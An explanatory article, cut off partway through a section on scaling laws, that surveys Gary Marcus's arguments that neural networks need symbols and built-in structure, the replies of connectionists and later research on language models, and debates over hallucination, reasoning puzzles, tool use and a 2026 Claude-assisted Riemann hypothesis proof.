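# Gary Marcus's critique of deep learning, language models and near-term AGI claims

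## Why Marcus thinks neural networks need symbols and built-in structure

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist, an emeritus professor at New York University and one of the best-known critics of current AI methods. He earned his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under the psychologist Steven Pinker, studying how children learn grammar. He founded the machine-learning start-up Geometric Intelligence, which Uber later acquired, and then co-founded the robotics company Robust.AI. His books include *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), on neural networks and human thought; *Kluge* (2008), on the haphazard design of the mind; *Rebooting AI* (2019), written with the computer scientist Ernest Davis; and *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024). He also writes the newsletter "Marcus on AI".

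Marcus's argument began in child psychology. Since the 1990s he has argued that neural networks trained on data alone lack the human ability to hold a general rule and apply it to unfamiliar things. He concludes that such networks will not, by themselves, reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as flexible and resourceful as a person across most kinds of problem.

### Networks and symbols

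A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections. Each unit holds a number, called its activation, and each connection multiplies the number passing along it by a weight. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the input units hold the brightness of the pixels, layers of "hidden" units combine those numbers, and ten output units stand for the digits 0 to 9. The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless. Training compares each answer with the correct one. An algorithm called back-propagation then calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and shifts that weight slightly to reduce the error. After many thousands of examples the answers are mostly right, although nobody has written down a rule for recognising a 7. Deep learning is this procedure applied to networks with many layers.

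In a symbolic program, a programmer writes the rule down. A shop's software might contain the line "total cost = item cost × number ordered". The names in that line are symbols, which are discrete tokens that explicit rules can operate on. They serve as variables, or placeholders for any value, so the line works for an order of three million widgets even if nobody has ever ordered that many. Marcus calls this an operation over variables. He asks whether the mind contains such rules and whether a neural network can learn them from examples.

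### From "breaked" to *The Algebraic Mind*

Children who have been saying "came" and "broke" correctly later start to say "comed" and "breaked". The traditional explanation is that they have learned the rule "add -ed" and are overusing it. In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland offered a rival account based on a small network that contained no explicit rule. It learned to turn verb stems into past tenses and made similar errors along the way. Psychologists who model the mind with such networks are called connectionists.

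Marcus, Pinker and colleagues responded with *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), which analysed 11,521 irregular past-tense utterances from the everyday speech of 83 children. Errors such as "breaked" were rare, at a median of 2.5% of irregular forms. The error rate also did not follow the proportion of regular verbs in the speech of parents or children, although it should have if changes in the input were driving a single network from rote to rule-like behaviour. Marcus and his colleagues proposed that speakers have a memory for irregular forms and a rule that can add -ed to any verb, and that the rule applies unless a remembered form blocks it. In *Why do children say "breaked"?*, Marcus pointed out that adults do the same with rare verbs, and that many say "strived" because "strove" is hard to retrieve.

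*More overregularizations after all* (2000) challenged the low error rate with evidence that three closely followed children had gone through substantial periods of error, and that one boy's much higher rate fitted the memory-and-rule account poorly.

*The Algebraic Mind* turned this quarrel about verbs into a general argument. Its third chapter, *Relations between Variables*, carries most of the weight, and the reasoning comes down to four steps:

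1. People apply some rules to any value of a variable, including values they have never met.
2. A common type of network, which spreads each variable over several units and learns by back-propagation, adjusts the connections to each output unit separately, using only the cases in its training data.
3. Such a network therefore cannot carry a rule over to a unit for which the training data never illustrated that rule.
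4. The mind must therefore contain something that this type of network lacks, namely operations defined in advance for every value of a variable.

Marcus cites invented words as evidence that people do this. A speaker who meets the verb "outgorbachev" can immediately produce "outgorbacheving". He focuses on rules that give every new input its own new output, the simplest being copying, because nobody can apply such rules from memory alone. He does not claim that all human learning works this way. When experimenters secretly distorted the feedback people received while pointing at targets, people corrected their aim mostly near the spots where they had received the distorted feedback.

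### Why 1111 becomes 1110

Suppose 1010 gives 1010, 0100 gives 0100, 1110 gives 1110 and 0000 gives 0000. When Marcus asked people what 1111 gives, they said 1111. A network trained on these examples, with one input unit and one output unit per digit, generally returns 1110.

The reason lies in the learning rule. For the connection from unit *i* to unit *j*, back-propagation changes the weight by

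$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,\delta_j\,x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the activation of the sending unit, $\delta_j$ is the error signal at the receiving unit and $\eta$ is a small constant that sets the speed of learning. All four training items end in 0. The last input unit therefore has $x_i = 0$ every time, the product is zero, and the connections leaving that unit never move from their random starting values. At the other end, the last output unit has a target of 0 every time. Whenever its output is above 0, the correction pushes it down, and nothing ever pushes it up. By the end of training it gives 0 for practically any input.

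The other three output units have learned to copy their digits, but this doesn't help the fourth, because the error signal for each output unit depends only on that unit's own target. The units influence one another indirectly through the hidden layer they share. Marcus argues that this is not enough, because the connections from the hidden layer to each output unit still have to be learned separately.

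Read as binary numbers, the training items are all even, and the network has copied the test item, 15, as 14. Marcus ran these simulations in 1997, and in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) he recalled getting the same failure on odd numbers with a wide variety of settings. Adding hidden units and layers made no difference. He also trained a network to invert all sixteen four-digit binary numbers, turning each 1 into a 0 and each 0 into a 1, and then to copy only even numbers. It still could not copy 1111, even though the inversion training had used the last digit often, so the network does not fail just because a unit has never been switched on.

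Marcus adds that the network's answer, 1110, is not a mathematical error, because a final 1 never appears in the training data. The network has made a different inference from the one people make.

Several changes do solve the problem:

- **One unit for the whole number.** A single connection with a weight of 1 copies any value, and a handful of examples is enough to find that weight. The price is that such a network can learn little else. It could never learn a telephone directory, where the number has no systematic relation to the name.
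- **Shared weights.** If the designer forces all four columns to use the same weight, learning to copy three of them settles the fourth. Convolution, the standard technique in image recognition, does something similar by applying the same weights at every position in a picture, so that a circle on the left counts as the same shape on the right.
- **Registers.** These are memory cells that hold a value, combined with built-in operations such as "copy" or "compare" that work on any content. Digital computers work this way, and Marcus suspects that brains do too.
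- **Different encodings or training.** Adding odd numbers to the examples removes the problem trivially. More interestingly, *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) traces success or failure on this sort of task to how the designer presents the inputs and which training procedure is used.

Marcus says in the book that some neural networks can follow rules, although people often read it as denying this. He claims that the ones that succeed do so because somebody has built in an operation over variables, whether or not they call it that. This makes his position more defensible but also harder to refute, since any successful network could be said to contain a hidden rule. The even-and-odd problem stayed in use as a test. *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks* (2019) describes later attempts to solve it by giving networks suitable built-in biases.

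### The infant experiments

If rules over variables are basic to the mind, they should appear early. In January 1999 Marcus and three colleagues published three experiments in *Science*, each with 16 infants about seven months old. For two minutes an infant heard three-syllable "sentences" with a fixed pattern, such as ABA ("ga ti ga") or ABB ("ga ti ti"). The infant then heard sentences made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" or "wo fe fe", from a loudspeaker behind a flashing light. The researchers timed how long the infant looked towards the light. If infants looked longer when the pattern was unfamiliar, that would mean they had noticed the change. Memory for particular syllables could not explain the difference, because every syllable was new.

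| Patterns compared | Alternative explanation tested | Mean looking time, familiar pattern | Mean looking time, unfamiliar pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | Memory for particular syllables | 6.3 s | 9.0 s |
| ABA and ABB, different syllables | Learning sequences of speech features, such as voiced and unvoiced consonants | 5.6 s | 7.35 s |
| AAB and ABB | Noticing only whether a syllable is immediately repeated | 6.4 s | 8.5 s |

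In each of the first two experiments, 15 of the 16 infants looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern, and in the third all 16 did. Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants extract algebra-like rules in addition to learning statistically, which other laboratories had already shown they do.

This evidence is much weaker now than it was in 1999. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, repeated the study closely in four laboratories with 96 infants and the original recordings, and did not reproduce the effect. *ManyBabies 3* (2025) was larger and had a looser design, testing 839 infants aged five to twelve months in 30 laboratories. It found no significant difference in looking times, and its Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence that there was no effect. Of the 31 samples, 30 showed no sign of rule learning. *Brief Report*,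 which followed 86 of those infants over six months, also found none. The question is not quite settled, because dozens of earlier studies had reported the effect, as the *ManyBabies 3* team acknowledged. But two coordinated attempts, one of them very large, deserve more weight than a run of small positive results. They mainly weaken the claim that the ability is present in infancy. Marcus's argument about networks depends only on the evidence from adults, who still copy 1111 and say "outgorbacheving".

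### What the connectionists answered

When the replies came, everyone still accepted the infant result. James McClelland and David Plaut agreed that a network generalises only where a new item activates some of the same units as the old ones. But they argued that this overlap need not be present in the raw input, because a network can learn internal representations. Seven months of listening might give an infant a way of encoding "same as the last syllable" or "louder than the last syllable", and ordinary statistical learning over those codes would then explain the infants' generalisation. Marcus agreed about the overlap but concluded that models of that class are the wrong ones, because people can generalise to items that share nothing relevant with what they learned from.

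Within a year, others had built at least nine working models. Marcus had used Jeffrey Elman's word-predicting network as his main example of failure, but Elman and Mark Seidenberg reported a version that succeeded. Marcus objected that its training signal came from an external supervisor that applied a rule, outputting 1 if two syllables matched and 0 otherwise. In *Generalization In Simple Recurrent Networks*, Vilcu and Hadley also disputed the conclusions Elman drew from his simulations. Altmann and Dienes reported a network that learned new sentences faster when the sentences followed the old pattern, and suggested that infants may not be so different from statistical learners. Marcus and a colleague found a case where that network wrongly predicted infants' behaviour. After "wo fe wo", it predicted that infants would look longer at "fe wo fe", but they looked longer at "fe wo wo".

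Marcus sorted the models in a table and found that all the successful ones contained an operation that applies to every instance of a variable. The clearest case is a pair of networks by Peter Dominey and Franck Ramus, identical except that one had register-like memory and a comparison operation. Only that one captured the infant data. For the other four successful models, though, Marcus entered "probably yes" under "captures free generalization", and he was himself a party to the dispute. Twenty years later, Alhama and Zuidema were still reviewing the rival models in *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* (2019).

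Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni ran a cleaner test in 2017. They gave networks simple commands made of familiar words in new combinations, and the networks failed badly whenever success depended on recombining parts systematically. Marcus cited this as confirmation that his old conjectures held for modern systems. In 2023 Lake and Baroni published a network that did generalise systematically. They used a standard transformer, the design behind today's language models, but trained it on a long series of small artificial languages in which the words kept changing their meanings, so that it could succeed only by recombining parts. This result counts against the view that systematic generalisation needs purpose-built symbolic machinery. McClelland and Plaut would also have predicted it, since the ability came from earlier learning. However, the network still failed on outputs longer than those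 it had trained on, which is the kind of extrapolation problem Marcus described in 1997.

### Innate structure, AlphaZero and the debate with LeCun

If learning from examples alone is not enough, something has to be there before learning starts. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes this as a function:

cognition = *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate formats of representation, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. A blank slate would have *r* and *k* at zero and *a* close to zero. Marcus thinks AI researchers drift towards the blank slate without discussing it, and that this is a mistake.

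Marcus tested his argument on the strongest evidence against it, the game-playing programs of the AI company DeepMind. In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which reached superhuman strength at the board game Go by playing against itself, "starting *tabula rasa*" in the company's words. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. The programs learned how to judge positions and choose moves, including much of the strategy that human players had built up over centuries. But Marcus pointed out that the programmers had supplied the rules, the layout of the board, convolution, and Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible moves and countermoves and keeps statistics on the results. For Go they also added a way of exploiting the board's symmetry under rotation and reflection, which they left out for chess because it would have done harm there. DeepMind's earlier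 system for Atari video games had contained neither the rules nor tree search, so in Marcus's view the later, more impressive programs had more built into them.

Marcus considers it indisputable that DeepMind built in more than it advertised. He calls the claim that AI in general would benefit from more innate structure the weaker half of the case, because nobody had searched systematically for structure that helps across many tasks. He also guessed that a system covering both Atari and board games would need more built-in machinery than the programs for either had used. DeepMind's next program, MuZero, went against that guess. It learned its own model of how each game responds to moves, without a rulebook to plan from, and played Go, chess, shogi and Atari games at a very high level. It kept the tree search, which the programmers had built in.

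Marcus had argued the same disagreement in person on 5 October 2017, when he debated Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, at NYU. He brought a list of ten things that an AI system might need from the start. Some concerned the physical world: objects, places and paths, what an object can be used for, continuity in space and time, causality, and that a thing stays the same when it moves. Others were more abstract: structured representations, operations over variables, the difference between a kind and an individual, and the ability to weigh costs against benefits. When the moderator, the philosopher David Chalmers, pressed LeCun on the list, LeCun answered, by Marcus's account, that none of the ten needed to be innate.

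Marcus replied by quoting LeCun's own 1989 paper on convolution, which said that generalisation improves as the amount of built-in knowledge grows. The quotation shows that both men accept some built-in structure and differ about how much, but it does not show that the other nine items belong on the list. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich described to Marcus what was probably the more common view in the field. He thought most machine-learning researchers found symbolic rules useful for engineering but too "heavy-handed" to belong in a theory of general intelligence.

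### *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*

At the start of 2018, Marcus gathered these complaints into the paper that made him known to AI researchers as a critic. In it he listed ten limits of deep learning and asked whether it was "approaching a wall", an image he reused in a 2022 essay.

Four of Marcus's criticisms concern data. Deep learning needs a lot of it, transfers poorly to changed situations, assumes a stable world and gives answers that cannot be fully trusted. His best examples come from other researchers' experiments. A successor to DeepMind's Atari system mastered the brick-breaking game Breakout but failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang added one irrelevant sentence to passages in a reading test, average accuracy across sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%.

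Another four of the ten concern what networks represent. Marcus argued that networks had no natural way to handle the nested structure of sentences, struggled with inferences that go beyond the text, did not combine well with existing knowledge such as Newton's laws, and could not inherently tell causation from correlation. The remaining two are practical objections, that networks are opaque and that it is hard to build reliable engineering on them. He attributed many of the ten to networks' failure to extrapolate beyond their training examples, and he centred the discussion on the 1997 result of *f*(15) = 14.

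In the paper, Marcus wrote, "I don't think that we need to abandon deep learning." He called it one tool among many, "a power screwdriver" in a world that also needs hammers. He conceded that purely symbolic systems had often proved brittle, and he wanted to combine them with deep learning, an approach now usually called neurosymbolic AI. He also wanted harder tests and more attention to child psychology.

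*Limitations of Deep Neural Networks* (Tsimenidis, 2020) discusses Marcus's ten points and largely agrees with him, warning that quick success may have "intoxicated" the research community. Later systems posed a stronger challenge to his critique. Most of the headings in Marcus's paper include the words "thus far", and some of the limits it describes were soon overcome. Marcus had written that deep learning lacked any mechanism for learning from a verbal definition, using the invented word "schmister", a sister over the age of 10 but under 21, as an example. Large language models, which are networks trained to predict text on a vast scale, now routinely handle such definitions without the explicit variables that he had said the task draws on.

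## What language models lack, and whether symbolic software supplies it

Large language models (LLMs) can handle a word like "schmister", but Marcus thinks they still have the gap he found in older networks. He argues that training teaches an LLM only to predict the next piece of text, which it can do well without a world model. By a world model he means an explicit record of things, their properties and their relations that a system can consult and update. Without that record, a system has nothing to check its sentences against. In his view, more text and larger networks improve the predictions but never produce the record, so a pure LLM, one that answers without outside programs, databases or checkers, will keep producing hallucinations, false statements that it presents as fact.

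The description of language models as text predictors is now only partly accurate. Companies still begin by training a model to predict text, but they then train it further by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. The finished model still produces text piece by piece, but its training has favoured correct answers as well as likely wording.

### World models and hallucination

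Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), used the board game Othello to test whether prediction alone can produce a world model. They trained a small language model on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules, and it learned to propose legal moves almost without error. They could read the position of the pieces from the model's activations. When they edited those activations to flip a piece, the model's proposed moves changed to suit the altered board, which showed that it had built a record of the board and was using it.

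Keyon Vafa and colleagues reported a less favorable result in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained a network on turn-by-turn routes of New York taxi rides, and it nearly always gave valid directions. But the map implied by its answers contained streets that do not exist, and its performance fell sharply when the researchers forced detours. Marcus is therefore wrong if he means that prediction cannot produce any model of the world, but he has a better case if he means that it cannot produce one that stays accurate when conditions change. He cites chess, where LLMs could recite the rules and still make illegal moves.

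Marcus attributes hallucination to the way neural networks store information about individuals. In *The Algebraic Mind* he argued that a mind needs something like a database, with a separate entry for each individual. A network without one stores what it has learned about a person in the same weights as what it has learned about similar people, so it can attribute the group's properties to the individual. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Marcus recalls that he had called such overgeneralisation "an inevitable downside". He has illustrated it with the actor Harry Shearer, whom ChatGPT described as British although he comes from Los Angeles.

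In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and his colleagues put much of the blame elsewhere, but they agreed that training a model to predict text leaves it with some minimum rate of error. No pattern connects people's names to their birthdays, so a model has to memorise each one. They calculated that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. More data helps little, because it also adds more facts that appear only once.

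But a model can also decline to answer, and Kalai and colleagues argued that the usual tests discourage this. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability $p$ of being right expects $p$ points from guessing, so guessing always pays. They proposed announcing a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. The expected score from a guess is then

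$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75%, an error costs three points, and a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for language models. The older model, o4-mini, answered nearly every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. Errors fell by about two-thirds without an added database or reasoning engine, but more than half of the answers the newer model gave were still wrong.

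To decline questions sensibly, a model needs some internal signal of whether it has the relevant information. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found part of this mechanism in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The model they studied declined to answer by default, and activity associated with familiar names switched that default off. Some hallucinations occurred when a name was familiar enough to do this but the model had no further facts about it. An LLM can therefore check itself to some degree without an explicit record, so Marcus's premise that it cannot check itself at all is too strong. His conclusion that pure LLMs are unreliable still fits these figures from 2025 well enough.

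### Apple's puzzles

The argument about reasoning intensified in June 2025, when Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They studied "reasoning models", LLMs trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. They used four puzzles (the Tower of Hanoi, checker jumping, river crossing and stacking blocks) because ordinary mathematics tests may overlap with training data. They could raise the difficulty of each puzzle one step at a time, and a simulator checked every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ discs takes $2^n - 1$ moves.

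Standard models matched or beat reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, but reasoning models did better on those of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both kinds solved none. On the Tower of Hanoi, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the seven-disc puzzle less than 80% of the time and almost never solved the eight-disc one. As they neared the sizes they couldn't solve, the models wrote shorter chains of reasoning, although they hadn't reached their length limit. Supplying the solution algorithm in the prompt barely helped.

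Alex Lawsen raised two objections to Apple's tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply he wrote with Claude partly as a joke. The first was that models can write only a limited amount, and the largest Hanoi puzzles need tens of thousands of moves. Models did well when asked instead for a short program that prints the moves. The second, more damaging objection was that Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of travellers and a three-seat boat, which have no solution.

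Marcus correctly replied that output limits cannot explain the failure at eight discs, since that puzzle takes only 255 moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication by researchers in Spain, again found that models struggled at around eight discs, even when they worked in stages. But it also found that they easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs once the puzzles were solvable. The replication therefore supports Apple's Hanoi result but undercuts most of its river-crossing result. Marcus welcomed the programs as evidence for his own view, since code is symbolic.

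Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the 20-disc puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. They asked a small LLM for one move at a time, while an ordinary program passed along the position and took votes among repeated answers. Single models have also solved problems much harder than Apple's puzzles. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compares the "accuracy collapse" with the gold-medal scores that reasoning models reached at the International Mathematical Olympiad weeks later, and with a famous open problem that a general-purpose OpenAI model solved in one attempt in May 2026. After these two results, the Apple study no longer supports the broader claim that such models cannot reason through hard problems, though neither result shows that a model can carry out a long mechanical procedure without slips.

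### The four-step remedy and its opponents

Marcus set out what he would build instead in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). His goal was "robust" AI, which would apply what it knows across a wide range of problems as reliably as an ordinary adult. He tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with a story about leaving clothes at the dry cleaner's. Asked where the clothes were, it placed them at somebody's mother's house. A system that had tracked the clothes would not have made this mistake, and he proposed four steps towards one:

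1. **A hybrid architecture** that combines learning from data with operations over variables.
2. **Large-scale knowledge**, some of it abstract and causal, such as what containers do and what happens when somebody tips one over.
3. **Reasoning** that can draw new conclusions from that knowledge, including when it is incomplete.
4. **Cognitive models**, Marcus's name there for the records of people, objects and events that a system builds and updates as a story or situation unfolds.

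Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, had debated Marcus in Montreal in December 2019. Bengio agreed that networks needed to reason, grasp causes and generalise to new situations, but he wanted to achieve this by extending deep learning. One of his main tools was attention, a mechanism that lets a network focus on a few items at a time. He thought classical symbolic systems had failed because they learned poorly from large amounts of data, handled uncertainty badly, searched inefficiently and used symbols that had no connection to perception.

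*What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* (2022), by Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, accepts that symbolic reasoning matters but argues that people, and perhaps networks, learn it from experience and culture. Marcus answered that this conceded much of his case, because a hybrid may be worth building whether or not its symbolic abilities are innate. Scientific American reported that LeCun has also called neurosymbolic methods "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Back-propagation works by small adjustments, and a rule that either applies or does not cannot be adjusted slightly. Tool use largely avoids this difficulty, because a company can let a model call a program, then score the final answer and train the model on that score without sending error signals through the program.

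Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objected to the whole strategy of building in human knowledge. *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) reviews the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers made early gains by encoding what people know, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually did better. Sutton still holds this view, and told *Nature* that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". His essay is partly compatible with Marcus's position, because it names learning and search as the two methods that keep improving with computing power, and Marcus counts search over explicit moves as symbolic. Sutton also doubts that LLMs are the way to general intelligence, but for almost the opposite reason to Marcus. He thinks they depend too much on human text.

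### Has tool use vindicated him?

Marcus believes that events have proved him right. In a 2025 essay, he points to OpenAI's o3 and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, which could write and run Python programs while answering. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known deep-learning pioneers, had mocked hybrids in 2018 and said that recent progress came from data, "not from people putting programs inside". Marcus replies that adding a code interpreter is doing exactly that. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of abstract reasoning, agrees with him on the terminology, saying that an LLM combined with a code interpreter is obviously neurosymbolic.

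Marcus made a stronger claim in April 2026, after the source code of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code leaked. *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* singled out a file called print.ts, with 3,167 lines, 486 branch points and 12 levels of nested conditions, and called it classical symbolic AI. Claude Code, he wrote, "isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic." The file is weak evidence for this, because any large program is full of if-then conditions, including many programs that nobody would call intelligent. Testing the claim requires measuring how much the surrounding software adds to a given model, and how much the model adds to given software.

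The developer Jeremy Berman came close to measuring the effects of both the software and the model, using ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games whose rules the player has to work out. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had an official score of 30.2%. Berman gave it Claude Code, a command for making moves and a log of what had happened, with no code written for the test, and it scored 96.2% on the 25 public games. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same set-up but with OpenAI's own coding agent, scored 73.7% and needed about three times as many actions. Both the software and the model made a large difference.

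NVIDIA (2026) reached 100% on the public games with Opus 5 inside a general coding agent that adds lasting memory and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. ARC Prize, which runs the test, also has a semi-private set of games, and Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives two scores on that set for one OpenAI model. These two scores are more directly comparable than Opus 5's, which probably come from different games. The companies themselves reported the mathematics and general-knowledge scores below.

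| Test | Model | Without tools, or with the standard set-up | With tools, or with a fuller set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition | o3 | 88.9% | 98.4% with Python |
| Humanity's Last Exam, hard academic questions | Grok 4 | about 25% | about 39% with Python and web search |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 96.2% (Berman), 100% (NVIDIA), public games |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% with OpenAI's own software |

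Tools help every time, as Marcus says. But the scores in the third column have been rising too. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.37%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up. That is hard to reconcile with his statement that progress no longer comes from scaling and training.

Whether any of this vindicates Marcus depends on what "neurosymbolic" means, and people use the word for at least three designs. One puts symbols inside the network, for example in registers. *The Algebraic Mind* was mainly about this design, and no leading LLM openly uses it. Another joins a network to a purpose-built symbolic reasoner. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, for example, a language model suggests a line or point to add to a diagram, and a deduction engine works out what follows. The loosest design is a network that calls ordinary software, such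 as a Python interpreter.

Purpose-built reasoners have had real but narrow successes. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) was encouraged by AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, which together had just reached silver-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard by writing their proofs in ordinary language, and OpenAI's had no tools. More recently, Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a reasoner with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public part of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the series, for a tiny fraction of a cent per task. Combined with a neural system, it reached 31.53% on a contest leaderboard, beating either one alone. That result supports the case for hybrids,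 but the score is far below what general models have achieved on other tests by calling ordinary software.

Critics therefore accuse Marcus of redefining the term to fit whatever worked. The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen adds that connectionists had long foreseen networks using external symbol systems. In 1986 Rumelhart, McClelland, Hinton and Paul Smolensky described how a person multiplies two three-digit numbers on paper. The brain only has to recognise small sums and write down the results, and the paper holds the symbols. An LLM with a Python interpreter looks much like their example.

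Marcus was already using the broad meaning of "symbolic" in his 2018 paper, where he gave "lines in computer programs" as an example of the symbolic AI he wanted to combine with deep learning. In his 2020 paper, he also counted a robot hand from OpenAI as a hybrid, because a conventional algorithm chose the moves for a Rubik's cube while a neural network controlled the fingers. When somebody asked why he treats the labs' use of symbolic tools as a failure, he replied "I don't!" and pointed to his essays on o3 and Claude Code.

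In his 2018 paper, Marcus assigned perception to the neural network, and inference and abstraction to the symbolic system. In Berman's test, Opus 5 did the abstraction itself. It wrote 269 programs as it played, including search routines for 23 games and working simulators for nine of them. A simulator of a game is an explicit world model, so Marcus was right that having one helps. But Opus 5, a network trained on data, wrote the simulators without being asked to, and nobody had built a world model into it.

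### The Riemann hypothesis

The same question came up over a much harder problem on 20 November 2026, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checkers had accepted the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

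Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but cautioned against reading too much into it. An exceptional mathematician had guided the work for months, and Marcus thought current AI could not have done it alone. The work also relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Medicine and business have nothing like it. He compared the result to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, a triumph of brute force that did not generalise to much else.

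Alpöge himself gives Claude a larger part. In his announcement, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that he set the direction by combining two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and that afterwards "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He credits Claude with a suggestion about how long a certain chain of constructions should be, which he expected to astonish other mathematicians. He works for the company that sells Claude, so he has some reason to be generous with credit. Still, his firsthand account describes a system that contributed ideas, which does not sound much like Deep Blue.

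Human guidance is also a weaker objection in general than in this case. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, notes that *Quanta* contrasted this case with the 377 mathematical results OpenAI had released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

Marcus also wrote that the proof ran to 250,000 pages and had yielded no new techniques so far. He took the page count from Alpöge's announcement, but Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge admitted the following Monday that the figure was a joke. The written draft is about 60,000 pages. According to McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, a team at Anthropic used Claude to cut the Lean version to about 300,000 lines within days, and the company Axiom extended the method to related hypotheses, for now assuming three published theorems. Understanding the proof has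 taken longer. The 265-page guide in Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, still rested on thirteen unproved statements in its second version.

Marcus described Lean as a "symbolic AI solving system", which makes its role unclear. Lean can fill in small steps automatically, but it mainly checks arguments that somebody else supplies, and it did not come up with the strategy. Claude and Alpöge also produced the formal proof, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks is probably longer than all the Lean code people had ever written. In the terms of Marcus's 2020 programme, Mathlib supplied large-scale knowledge and Lean checked the reasoning, but most of the reasoning came from a neural network and a mathematician.

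His point about verification is harder to dismiss. Lean can check whether a step in a proof is valid, which gives a model a reliable signal to learn from and lets it discard bad ideas with little computation. Nobody has a comparable checker for a diagnosis or a business plan. When OpenAI released its results in October, Marcus wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that the system might be a real step towards AGI, or only a clever use of Lean in a field where answers can be checked. He complained that OpenAI had not disclosed its procedure or failure rate, and without those an outsider has little basis for deciding which it is.

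## His forecasts on scaling, AGI and the AI market

Marcus has used his view of what language models lack to forecast how far they will improve, when AGI will arrive and whether AI companies will make money. Most of these forecasts depend on scaling, the practice of improving models by increasing their size, training data and computing power.

### What a scaling law says

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls in a regular way as scale increases. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After seeing the first three words, a model gives "chocolate" some probability. The loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, and the model's loss is the average over a long text.

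Suppose loss $L$ falls as computing power $C$ to the power −0.05, as in one of Kaplan's fits. Then ten times the computing power gives

$$\frac{L(10C)}{L(C)} = 10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$$

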